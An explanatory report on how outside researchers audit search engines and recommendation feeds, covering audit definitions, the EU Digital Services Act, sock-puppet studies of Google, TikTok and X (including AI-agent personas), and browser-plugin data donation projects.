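# Auditing the search results and recommendations of large platforms from outside: methods, access and power

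## What is an outside audit of a platform, and why would anyone need one?

An outside audit of a platform is a systematic test of what a search engine, social network or online shop shows people, run by someone who does not work for the company. The auditor may send the same few hundred queries to Google every day and note which websites come first, or open TikTok accounts that pose as teenagers and log the recommended videos. Academics have published such tests since about 2012. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 of them. Of these, 29 looked for distortion, such as a political slant in search results, and 21 looked for discrimination against groups of people. The rest dealt with misuse of data or content and with classification errors.

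### How search results and feeds come about

Google describes search in three stages. Programs called crawlers fetch web pages, other software analyses the pages and stores them in an index of hundreds of billions of pages, and when someone types a query, the search engine matches it against the index and puts the most relevant pages first. Google's *Helping people and businesses learn how Search works* lists meaning, relevance, quality and usability among the ranking factors, but the company does not publish how much each one counts.

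A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders the items a user sees in a feed without having asked for them. The one at X (formerly Twitter) is the best documented, because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) describe four stages. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts the user doesn't follow but whose posts seem to match the user's interests. It scores each candidate by predicting how the user will react; in notes that accompanied the 2023 release, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Filters, some of which run before the scoring, remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag. Finally, the software mixes the remaining posts with advertisements. Other companies' feeds probably work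 in roughly this order, but outsiders have much less information to check this against.

Search and recommendation systems build each page on the spot, for one person at one moment, and that person doesn't see anyone else's page. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) point out in *Auditing Algorithms* that these systems also change often and without notice, and that the public has no record of what people saw. Only the company can compare what millions of users see.

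Some harms appear only in that comparison. In 2012 the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched Google for her own name and found an advertisement that wrongly suggested she had an arrest record. A colleague's name brought up a neutral advertisement from the same firm. Either result alone could have been a fluke. Sweeney then collected the advertisements for more than 2,000 names and found that those for typically Black names were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest. According to Metaxa and colleagues, even this could not establish the cause, because the advertisers may have targeted the names or Google's software may have learned which wording drew more clicks.

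That users seem content is also little evidence that a platform ranks results fairly. In the 1970s American Airlines ran SABRE, a booking system that also showed travel agents rival airlines' flights. Staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they arranged the sorting rules to put American's flights first. The company's president told the US Congress that this advantage was the reason for building the system. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) begins with this case. Agents and competitors noticed the bias because some of the top flights were plainly longer and more expensive than the alternatives, and in 1984 regulators required that the sorting criteria and their weights be disclosed to anyone who asked. People scrolling through a feed are less likely to notice such bias because they have no list of alternatives to compare it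 with.

### Who counts as an auditor, and what an auditor can see

Researchers classify audits by the auditor's tie to the company, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) gives the usual definitions. In a first-party audit, the company examines its own system. In a second-party audit, a contractor examines it, often one of the big accounting firms. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the company.

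Usage varies, though. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, count the firms that EU law requires large platforms to hire every year as third-party auditors. But the platform selects and pays those firms, so it seems clearer to call their work a commissioned audit and keep the third-party label for people whom the platform does not pay. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses a narrower definition, arguing that a test without formal access to the system is not conventionally an audit. The disagreement is partly about words, but the word "audit" matters to the public, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) warns that without common standards nobody can easily verify a claim that a system has been audited.

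Third-party auditors mostly have black-box access, meaning they can give a system inputs and see its outputs, but can't see its code, data or settings. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast this with white-box access, which opens up the inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and the company's own test results. They argue against relying on black-box tests because an auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor chose. A company that knows the test can also correct its system's answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a compatible position, defending black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit because it yields concrete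 evidence about the actual system. For feeds, Bekavac and Mayer point out that black-box tests can show that a recommender behaves in some way, but not why.

How much an auditor loses by not seeing inside the system depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and had a simulated auditor estimate how far each one's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the model's internals did. That access was decisive in a second task, where the auditor had to catch a developer who reported the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. These were toy models, very different from a live feed, but the result fits the intuition that outsiders can measure outcomes fairly well but are badly placed to catch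 a company that treats its auditors differently from its users.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

Outside audits of platforms grew out of field tests of racial discrimination, not from accounting. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace them to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination that the law did not yet forbid. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large tests in which testers went through the process of looking for a home. The researchers matched the testers as closely as they could in everything but race, then compared how landlords and agents treated them.

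Two human testers always differ in more than one way, so later researchers often sent letters instead. In the best-known study, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four invented résumés each, and varied whether the name sounded white or Black. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Because the researchers chose which résumé carried which name, they could attribute a difference in the average response to the name.

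Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 to apply the same logic to internet platforms. They noted that the housing tests estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords rather than judging any one of them, whereas a platform audit examines a single named company, such as Google, which could hold up to 98% of a country's search market. They expected the company to fight back and thought the work would come to resemble investigative reporting.

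Sandvig and colleagues also insisted on many tests. In 2012, some YouTube uploaders marked videos with suggestive thumbnails as "responses" to popular news clips so that their videos would appear beside the clips. If YouTube recommends one such video to one viewer, they noted, there could be any number of reasons. The recommendation becomes a finding about the recommender only if the pattern holds widely.

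Their paper sketched five designs, among them a plain survey of users. Bandy's slightly different five are the ones that later reviews build on:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the code that makes up the algorithm and analyse it.
- In a direct scrape, researchers send systematic queries to the platform, through its ordinary pages or through an API (a channel through which a platform lets other software request data on the platform's terms), and save the answers.
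- In a sock puppet audit, researchers write programs that pose as ordinary users and record what the platform shows them.
- In a carrier puppet audit, the researchers' invented users affect the live system in ways that may reach real people, as when researchers buy advertisements and check who receives them.
- In a crowdsourced audit, researchers hire real users to test the platform and collect what they see.

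Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, extended the count to 176 studies of public-facing platforms published up to the end of 2024. Scraping without simulated user traits was the most common method, used in 87 studies. Another 48 scraped while imitating particular kinds of user, mostly with sock puppets, and 32 used crowdsourcing. Ten were carrier puppet studies, all about advertising. Urman and colleagues call this method "repurposing" because the researchers put the platform's own functions to a new use. Coverage of platforms was uneven, with 67 studies examining Google Search and five examining TikTok.

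Only one of the 176 studies read source code, and it looked at open-source news apps. The obvious reason is that large platforms keep their code secret. But even reading the code may not be enough to establish what an algorithm does. After Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, according to Sandvig and colleagues, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did, because the behaviour of such code depends on the data it processes.

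Each of the workable methods has a drawback. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) notes that a sock puppet is at best a proxy for a real person's activity. Crowdsourced audits record real people's screens, but by then researchers had managed them only on desktop computers, a limitation because so many people use these services on a phone.

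### Two people, one query, eight shared links

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) sets out the steps of a typical audit. The auditors start with a question, turn it into scenarios for bots or people to act out, record the platform's responses and analyse them. Most of the difficulty lies in the scenarios.

Suppose two people type the same query into the same search engine. Each gets ten links, and eight of the ten match. Together they have seen twelve different links, two thirds of which appeared in both lists. The search engine may have tailored the results to each person, but several other explanations fit equally well.

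They may have searched at different times, with a breaking news story changing the ranking for everyone in between. They may have been in different places. Google says that location and device affect results, and *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) cites an experiment in which results differed more as the distance between searchers grew. One of them may have been included in a test, since search companies constantly try out changes on live traffic. (SEOZoom, a marketing site, repeats Google's count of 13,280 such experiments in *How Search works*.) Results also vary somewhat at random, even under identical conditions. Finally, the results may have been personalised, meaning that they differed because of what the platform knows or infers about a particular user, for instance from past searches. Ulloa and colleagues also count location as personalisation, but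 it is better to keep the two apart here, because everyone in a town may get the same local results whatever their history.

One comparison cannot separate these causes, because all of them may have varied at once. The auditor needs a baseline, which comes from running the same query in the same place and the same minute on two fresh browser profiles with no history. Any difference between their results is noise. Over many repetitions, these identical profiles might share 9.5 of ten links on average. The auditor then gives one profile in each pair a browsing history, changes nothing else, and repeats the test. If the average falls to 8, history accounts for about 1.5 links in ten. If the identical profiles had shared only 8 to begin with, there would be no difference left to attribute to personalisation, and the original observation would have been noise.

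Ulloa and colleagues designed their tools to address this problem. Their programs wipe cookies and other stored data after every search routine, start each search on the exact minute and run the same search from several machines, so the researchers can measure how much the results vary for no visible reason. Such controls can lead to unexpected findings. In one early audit of Google that they summarise, browsing history and location changed the results significantly, but the simulated user's age and gender did not.

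### The data controller and the imbalance of information

The company that runs the search engine could probably solve the eight-links puzzle from its own logs, if these record when and where each search took place, which experiment each user was in and what each user's profile contained. EU data protection law defines the data controller as whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. For a platform's records of its users, that is normally the platform.

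The term "controller" assigns responsibility to a company for the people in its records, including a duty to give them a copy of their data on request. But each copy contains only that person's data, and the company keeps the data needed to compare users. This also puts outside auditors at a disadvantage in disputes. If an auditor reports that a feed favours some kind of content, the platform can check the claim against everything it served and reply that the sample was unusual, but the auditor can't check that reply. Metaxa and colleagues argue more generally that owning and understanding algorithmic tools and data increasingly gives power to those who can do so.

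### The Digital Services Act in outline

The EU has tried to narrow this gap with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms and search engines. The strictest duties apply to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, minors, public health or fundamental rights. The law lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in these risks. Very large platforms must also state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language and offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling.

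The DSA provides three routes for scrutiny. First, regulators can demand that a platform explain the design and logic of its recommender system. Second, an audit firm must assess every year whether the platform meets its DSA obligations, with a "reasonable" level of assurance according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes TikTok's auditors at KPMG admitting, in one of these commissioned audits, that they could not get enough evidence on every change to its recommender systems. Third, vetted researchers, whom a national regulator approves, can receive non-public data to study systemic risks. The DSA does not say whether such data can include source code.

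A researcher who opens fifty accounts or asks volunteers to install a browser plugin uses none of these routes, and can start an audit without a regulator's approval and often without the platform's knowledge.

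## How do auditors test a platform with accounts they control?

An auditor who controls the accounts, known as sock puppets, can decide what each one has searched for, watched and liked before the test begins, which nobody can do with real users. If two sock puppets differ in only one respect and the platform keeps showing them different things, the difference between the accounts is probably the cause.

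Most of these audits go through the same steps:

1. The auditors create accounts that match in everything the platform can see, such as age, device and language, apart from any trait they want to test.
2. They give each account a history, for instance by having a program watch videos on one topic. Some accounts get no history and serve as controls.
3. They run all the accounts at the same time, from locations they have chosen, usually by sending the traffic through servers in those places.
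4. They record what the platform shows each account, in order.
5. They classify the items, for instance as political or not. Language models now do much of this work, and people check a sample of the labels.
6. They compare the groups of accounts with each other. They also compare accounts with identical set-ups, to see how much the output varies anyway.

Many platforms' terms prohibit automated accounts, so auditors also have to avoid detection. They add pauses between actions, spread the activity over the day and give the accounts plausible names.

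### Measuring noise on Google

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) explains in detail how to separate personalisation from noise. It extends a 2013 paper and describes experiments on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo from autumn 2012 and spring 2013.

Results also varied for less obvious reasons. Google's data centres sometimes returned different results for the same query, probably because their copies of the index differed slightly. Earlier searches also affected later ones. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then immediately for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google listed the chain's shops in Hawaii as well as the local one. To see how long this effect lasted, they ran two queries in one browser and only the second query in another. When the two queries were less than ten minutes apart, the browsers shared only about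 seven of ten results for the second query. After ten minutes, the effect was gone.

The team therefore waited 11 minutes between searches, so a list of 120 queries took most of a day. All the accounts searched for the same thing at the same moment. They used the ordinary web page because a search engine's API sometimes returns different results. The team sent all the traffic to one fixed Google address from neighbouring internet addresses, which kept the data centre and the location the same. An auditor can't control which of Google's live experiments an account is assigned to.

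The researchers added a duplicate account to every test to measure the remaining noise. In the gender test, they created a male account, a female account, one with the gender "other", and a second female account identical to the first. Each account ran the 120 queries every day for 30 days.

They compared lists of results in two ways. The Jaccard index is the number of results that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct results across both. Two lists of ten that share eight links have an index of 8/12, or 0.67. Kendall's tau compares order. It is the number of pairs of results in the same order in both lists minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. In a pilot test, two browsers with the same set-up and no history had an average Jaccard index of 0.998 but a tau of only 0.88. For two lists with the same ten results, a tau of 0.88 means about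 three of the 45 pairs were in opposite orders. An auditor who looked only at order, without a duplicate browser for comparison, could have reported personalisation where there was none.

Suppose that, on average, the two female accounts differ on one result in ten, and the male account differs from the female control on three. The auditor then attributes two of the three to the declared gender. (This is slightly too low, because noise and treatment sometimes change the same result. If they act independently, the treatment changed about 2.2 in ten.)

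In the actual test, only whether the user was logged in and the location of the user's internet address had a measurable effect on both Google and Bing. The team found no effect beyond the noise from gender, age, browser, operating system, or the search and browsing histories it invented for people of different incomes, education levels and ethnic groups.

Invented histories may be too thin to trigger the personalisation that years of real use would. So the researchers also paid 200 people with Google accounts to run 80 searches through the team's server, which ran each search at the same moment from two fresh accounts. The real users' results were 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ from a fresh account's than the two fresh accounts' results were to differ from each other. For 100 Bing users, the figure was 15.8 points. The team checked the most personalised Google results by hand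 and found that most of the differences were again due to location. People who searched for a shop got branches in different places, even though all the requests reached Google from the same IP address. These figures are more than a decade old, and Google's search engine has changed a great deal since, but later auditors still use duplicate accounts.

### How quickly TikTok learns an interest

A feed's input is the account's own behaviour rather than a query the auditor can hold constant. Each video an account watches can affect which video comes next, so even identical accounts may end up with different recommendations. The auditor has to run several copies of each kind of account and compare averages. It also helps to know how much an account must do before its recommendations change.

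Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, measured this with 42 accounts in the summer of 2024. They gave a third of the accounts an interest in gaming, a third an interest in food and a third both. All appeared to be in the United States. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified every video in the "For You" feed as matching the account's interest or not, based on the video's description and hashtags. If the video matched, the account liked it, watched it again one to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, the account scrolled on after 5% to 10% of the video. Most accounts watched around 3,000 videos over a week.

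The researchers then used a statistical method to find the point in each run at which matching videos suddenly became more common. On average, this happened after about 66 videos for the gaming accounts, 140 for the food accounts and 93 for the accounts with both interests. In the 2026 journal version, published in EPJ Data Science, the rapid reinforcement also typically occurs within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of browsing. Over the whole week, matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming, 52% for food and 67% for both.

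Whether 52% is a lot depends on how many food videos an account with no interest in food would see. The team tried to measure this with neutral accounts, but TikTok detected and removed them. The researchers instead compared each account's feed with its own early videos and with the feeds of accounts that had the other interest. In the first five gaming runs, food videos made up between 2.3% and 3.6% of the feed, so the increase for the food accounts was very large.

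Roughly a third of the videos remained off-topic even in the gaming accounts' feeds. Once a gaming account's feed had settled, the chance that the next video was about gaming was 68% after a gaming video and 67% after any other. That looks more like a stable mix than a feed that keeps narrowing. But feeds that matched an account's interest more closely showed it fewer new hashtags, with a correlation of −0.92 among the gaming accounts.

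These speeds are probably near the upper limit of what a person would experience. Few people like and rewatch every gaming video they see and follow its creator, as the accounts did, and people also get bored. Baumann and colleagues can't explain why gaming videos increased faster than food videos. TikTok may have more gaming videos, or they may be easier for it to recognise.

### The 2024 US election on TikTok

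Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues used this method to test whether TikTok treated accounts that had watched Democratic videos the same way as accounts that had watched Republican ones. Their paper, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The team, at New York University Abu Dhabi, had previously audited YouTube.

Every week from 30 April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on 21 Android phones. Each account had a common American name and an age between 22 and 24. They faked the phones' GPS positions and routed their traffic to make them appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia, which represented Democratic, Republican and swing states respectively. In each state, the researchers trained three accounts a week on Democratic videos and three on Republican ones. Another three accounts a week in Georgia got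 no training and served as neutral controls.

To train an account, the researchers first played it up to 400 videos, for one minute each, from eight channels that supported one party. To keep the training comparable, they had collected 54 partisan channels and paired Democratic with Republican ones that had similar numbers of followers and likes. They left the account idle for 24 hours, then played ten videos an hour from its "For You" page for the rest of the week, each for up to ten seconds. They then wiped the phones and started again.

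Many runs failed. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own account of the work, reports that the Texas phones lost their connection in late July and August, when nobody was available to restore it. In other cases TikTok recognised an account as a bot and suspended it. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers matched each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, and cut the longer record to the length of the shorter. They kept only pairs in which both accounts had watched at least 150 videos. They had registered a threshold of 500 before the analysis, but many runs did not reach it. Of 567 experiments, 323 met the lower threshold.

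These 323 accounts received 284,093 recommendations, covering 176,252 different videos. The researchers could analyse only the 40,264 videos with an English transcript, and they checked samples of the rest to see whether the transcribed ones were representative. They used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, to label whether each video was political and whether it supported or attacked one of the parties, and used GPT-4 to settle disagreements. Three political science students labelled 500 transcripts so that the researchers could compare the models' labels with theirs.

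The researchers counted videos attacking one party as aligned with the other. For each account, they subtracted the share of political videos that were Democratic-aligned from the share that were Republican-aligned, giving a score between −1 and +1. If the feed favored neither party, the average score for accounts with Republican training should be about as far above zero as the average for accounts with Democratic training is below it. Averages of +0.6 and −0.4, for example, would mean the feed had a Republican skew.

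The team found a Republican skew in all three states. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos that agreed with their training than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Most of this gap came from videos attacking the account's own party, which Democratic accounts were shown 14.2% of the time and Republican accounts 5.8% of the time. Videos that praised the other party were rare for both groups, at 2.9% and 2.3%. The opposing videos shown to Democratic accounts tended to be about immigration, crime and foreign policy, while those shown to Republican accounts tended to be about abortion.

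Popularity alone is unlikely to explain the skew towards Republican videos in TikTok's recommendations. The researchers built 48 models of a feed driven only by publicly visible numbers such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts, and the skew in these models was much smaller than the one they had observed. Democratic videos had more engagement on most of the measures. Even on a combination of measures chosen to favour the Republican side, the difference in engagement would have had to be 9.4 times as large to account for the result. These tests don't rule out the influence of signals that only TikTok can see, above all how long people keep watching a video.

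The training is probably the study's weakest point. The channels matched in popularity, but eight of the 12 Democratic ones belonged to people in public office, while most of the Republican ones belonged to independent creators. TikTok may group users by the kind of creator they watch, so an account trained on independent commentators might get more partisan commentary than one trained on officials, whatever the party. The Republican training videos also contained somewhat more attacks on the other side. That difference was not statistically significant, and the share of attacks in an account's training didn't predict the share in its feed, but the researchers accept that the difference may have contributed to the results.

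So the accounts differed in more than party, and the study can't show whether the skew came from a rule inside TikTok or from a difference in the supply of videos. It is good evidence that new accounts trained in these two ways received lopsided feeds, but much weaker evidence that TikTok favoured Republicans as such, and the researchers don't claim that it did so deliberately. They also acknowledge that they had neutral accounts in only one state, that all the accounts represented young adults in their first week on the platform, and that the transcripts missed whatever a video conveyed through images or in Spanish.

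The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds had moved towards their own side. That fits the audit, but the sample was not representative, and people's politics may well affect how they describe their feeds.

TikTok responded during the study by enforcing its rules against bots. It stepped up detection after 11 November, less than a week after the election, and the researchers could collect no more data. They had wanted to see whether the skew would persist after the campaign.

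### How much politics was there to skew?

Because the partisan score covers only political videos, a feed can score as heavily skewed and still contain little politics. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 sock puppets around the same election and recorded 217,064 different videos. Even the accounts that engaged only with news and politics received an average of fewer than 0.30 news videos and about 1.60 political videos per browsing session. Ordinary users posted much more of the election content than news organisations did.

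That seems hard to reconcile with the finding that TikTok fills more than half of a feed with gaming or food within a week. The supply of videos may explain part of the difference. Baumann and colleagues chose gaming and food because both were common on TikTok, and news may be too scarce for the same process to start. TikTok may also hold political videos back, and an outside test of this kind can't distinguish between the two explanations.

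How accounts behave after training also affects what they are shown. In the *Nature* study, political content jumped right after training and then declined over the week, though it never fell to the level of the neutral accounts. This decline is roughly what one would expect, because the accounts watched every later video for the same ten seconds and so stopped showing any interest in politics. Baumann's accounts kept responding positively to every matching video. Auditors who want to know what TikTok shows "a Republican" therefore have to decide how that Republican reacts to each video, and their results depend partly on that decision.

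### Accounts run by AI agents

The choice of behaviour also makes it hard to isolate the effect of who the user is. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether X shows different posts to a 55-year-old than to a 25-year-old. Auditors usually write one script that acts like an older person and one that acts like a younger person. The two accounts then differ in what they follow and like as well as in their declared age, and either difference could have changed the feed.

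Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, define the quantity that the auditor is really after:

Δ<sub>π</sub>(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is the outcome, for example the share of toxic posts in the feed. S is what the platform can observe or guess about the user, here an age of 55 (s₁) or 25 (s₀). π is the user's behaviour, defined as a rule for reacting to each post, and E is the average over many runs. If 5% of posts are toxic in the feeds of accounts with a declared age of 55, and 4% are toxic for accounts with the same behaviour but a declared age of 25, then Δ is one percentage point. Since π is the same in both terms, the difference must come from the platform's response to the declared age.

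With one script for each type of user, the auditor estimates something else:

E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]

Here the behaviour changes along with the age, so more data can't separate the two effects. Morosini and colleagues conclude that existing audit designs can't estimate Δ. That is fair for scripts that act out a type of user, which most audits of feeds use, but too strong as a general rule, because Hannák's male and female accounts held behaviour fixed by running identical searches. On a feed, though, a script that treats every post alike expresses no interests, and one that likes every gaming video expresses only one. Either script could estimate Δ only for the very few users who behave like it.

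The team solved this by letting a language model, GPT-4o, decide how to react. Each of the 14 personas had an age, gender, home city, race, education and political outlook, drawn from US census data and the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters. One might be a conservative woman in her sixties. GPT-4o received the persona with each post and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The team instructed it to choose something other than ignoring at least once every five posts, so that X had some reactions to learn from.

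The researchers ran 80 accounts for each persona, 1,120 in all, from 5 to 28 November 2024. They randomly divided each persona's accounts into four groups of 20. One group displayed the persona's own characteristics. In each of the other three, they changed one characteristic that X could see or infer: the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location suggested by the internet address. They kept the same persona in GPT-4o's instructions, so an account could show X an age of 25 while behaving like a woman in her sixties.

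Every account had eight browsing sessions a day, each about ten minutes long. Four were in the "For You" feed and four in the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. The team logged more than 200,000 exposures, counting each post shown to an account as one exposure. Using both feeds also allowed a simpler comparison, between what the algorithm chose and what the same account saw in chronological order. Morosini and colleagues define amplification as the share of some kind of post in "For You" divided by its share in "Following", minus one.

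| Kind of post | Share in "Following" | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

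\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

These are relative changes. Toxic posts rose by 39%, but only from 3.9% to about 5.4% of the feed, and political posts rose by 14%, from 38% to about 43%. X's algorithm added right-leaning posts to everyone's feed in about the same proportion, so it wasn't simply matching users' views. It also removed left-leaning posts from the feeds of right-leaning accounts. Nearly all the extra toxicity went to left-leaning accounts.

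Amplification measures the full effect of switching between feeds, which includes more than ranking because "For You" also includes posts from accounts the agents don't follow. The "Following" feed depends on which accounts the agents initially chose to follow from X's suggestions. GPT-4o may also react to posts differently from the people it imitates, and X learned from those reactions. The comparison is sound for these accounts, but the percentages could be quite different for human users.

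The team designed the audit to test the effects of age, gender and location, but mostly found no significant effect when it pooled all the personas. For each account and day, the researchers took the share of a kind of post in "For You", subtracted its share in "Following", and tested whether the changed characteristic affected that difference. Of 18 combinations of characteristic and kind of post, two passed the usual 5% threshold, neither involving gender. An older displayed age raised the difference for toxic posts by 0.80 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the difference for polarising posts by 1.60 points. About one in 18 tests should pass by chance, and neither result remained significant after a correction for this.

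An average effect of zero can mean that X ignores these characteristics, or that it responds to them in opposite ways for different people. To find out which, the researchers estimated the effects for each persona separately. Of the 252 estimates, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance. For each of the six kinds of post, a test of all the personas together rejected the hypothesis that the characteristics had no effect. For left-leaning posts, seven of the persona-level effects were significant, but some were positive and others negative, so they cancelled out in the average.

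Morosini and colleagues treat this part as exploratory, which seems right with only 20 accounts in each group. The accounts were also new, so X had little behaviour to use and may have given more weight to profile details than it would for established users. The data come from a few weeks around one election, and this kind of platform changes quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran older TikTok audits after three years and found significantly different results. Still, if the persona-level effects are real, an audit that reports only the average for all users could miss discrimination against a particular group. Morosini's team suggests running hundreds of personas to find out which users X treats differently.

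## How can a browser plugin or donated data show what real users see?

Auditors can't reproduce a real user's years of searches, clicks and follows in a new account, so they have to ask real users for a record of what the platform shows them. Most often they ask volunteers to install a browser plugin, a small program added to Chrome or Firefox that copies what the platform displays. Where a plugin won't work, users can sometimes download their own data from the platform and pass it on. Both are forms of data donation, in which users give researchers a record of what a platform showed them or holds about them.

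The auditor loses some control in exchange, because real users search for different things, at different times and from different places.

### What a plugin does

A web page reaches the browser as HTML, the code that describes its text, links and layout. The browser then runs programs that change the page, for instance to load more posts as the user scrolls. A plugin reads the page after these changes, while the user is logged in, so it gets the version on the user's screen. Someone who opened the same address later would often see something different.

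A typical audit plugin works like this:

1. It waits until the user opens a page that the researchers want, such as a page of Google results.
2. It copies the page's HTML.
3. A second program, called a parser, finds the individual results or posts in the code and lists them in order, with their titles, addresses and positions. Some projects do this only after the upload. When the platform redesigns its pages, the researchers usually have to rewrite the parser.
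4. The plugin deletes or masks personal details.
5. It sends the rest to the researchers' server, with a random number in place of the volunteer's name.

Ramirez, Mangold and Stier (2026), in *GESIS Surf*, describe the masking step in detail. Their plugin, built at the German social science institute GESIS, has recorded the browsing of more than 1,000 people who also answer surveys. On most websites it saves clicks, scrolling and a full copy of each page. For sites on a list kept by the institute, such as webmail and banks, it saves the site's name but no copy of the page. For pornographic sites it hides the name too. Participants can also pause the recording for 15 minutes. The plugin applies these rules on the participant's own computer before it sends any data. The weakness is that it records any unlisted site in full, so it would copy a page from a small clinic's website unless someone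 had added the clinic to the list.

This is passive recording, because the plugin saves whatever the user happens to do. Other plugins do active querying, which means that they run searches chosen by the researchers from the volunteer's own browser, with the volunteer's cookies and login. All the volunteers then search for the same thing at about the same time, so the researchers can compare the results directly. (Some plugins also reorder a feed before the user sees it, which makes field experiments possible.)

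### The same searches from thousands of browsers

The non-profit AlgorithmWatch and researchers at the technical university in Kaiserslautern ran the best-known active project before the German federal election of September 2017, with the news site Spiegel Online as media partner. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2019) report in *What did you see?* that people installed the plugin 4,384 times. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plugin searched Google and Google News for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians and sent in the first page of results. About 500 people contributed on an average weekday.

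For each name and time, the researchers compared every pair of result lists and counted the links they shared. They subtracted this number from the average list length of about nine links and called the difference the space for personalisation. It was at most about two links for politicians and about 4.5 for parties. The highest value was for the CSU, which stands for election only in Bavaria. The differences shrank when the researchers looked only at German-language lists, and shrank again when they looked only at Berlin, so much of the difference came from location.

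The space for personalisation is an upper limit on how much Google tailored the results, because it also includes noise. Hannák's team could subtract the noise because they had run each real user's search from fresh accounts at the same moment, but the German volunteers' searches had no such control. The searches for one time slot were also spread over about half an hour. These flaws make the low figures more convincing, because even with the noise included, they left little room for personalisation.

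In the same study, for party names, two lists had different links in first place 11% of the time and in tenth place 89% of the time. The second figure exaggerates how much the lists differed, mostly because one extra local link near the top moves every link below it down a place. The links that two lists shared were largely in the same order.

Krafft and colleagues conclude that Google had removed one of the main conditions for a "filter bubble", the activist Eli Pariser's 2011 idea that personalised selection leaves people with separate sets of facts. Results for 16 names are not enough to support that conclusion. Searches for a party tend to bring up its own website, Wikipedia entry and Facebook page, whoever is searching. The researchers also left out the news stories that Google often puts above the ordinary results, because not every list had them, and political differences might well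 have been larger there.

The first Firefox version of the plugin gave every user the same identification number, so the team had to discard 34% of the donated Google links. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018), an earlier report, includes graphs from Google Trends, Google's public record of search volumes, that show searches for two of the less famous politicians clearly rising once the plugin was running. The team thought this hardly affected the results, because the plugin never clicked on a link, but could not check.

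Researchers in Australia extended the design in 2021 and 2022. Their plugin searched Google Search, Google News, Google Video and YouTube, and ADM+S, the research centre behind the project, counts 48 topics over the year, including Covid vaccines and the Tokyo Olympics. Bruns, Angus and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results*, report nearly 1,000 participants and 4.85 million donated result pages with nearly 42 million individual results. (A project page from ADM+S gives a total of over 350 million results, without explaining how it counts them.)

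Result lists for the name of Scott Morrison, then prime minister, had an average similarity of 0.91 in October 2021, on a scale where 1 means the same results in the same order. Similarity fell on 15 October, when reports of a press conference entered the results, and again from 23 October, when Google temporarily showed fewer ordinary links. Neither drop was related to who was searching. Clear personalisation was rare, and the example Bruns and colleagues give is again based on location, as people who searched for "vaccine" got vaccination centres near them.

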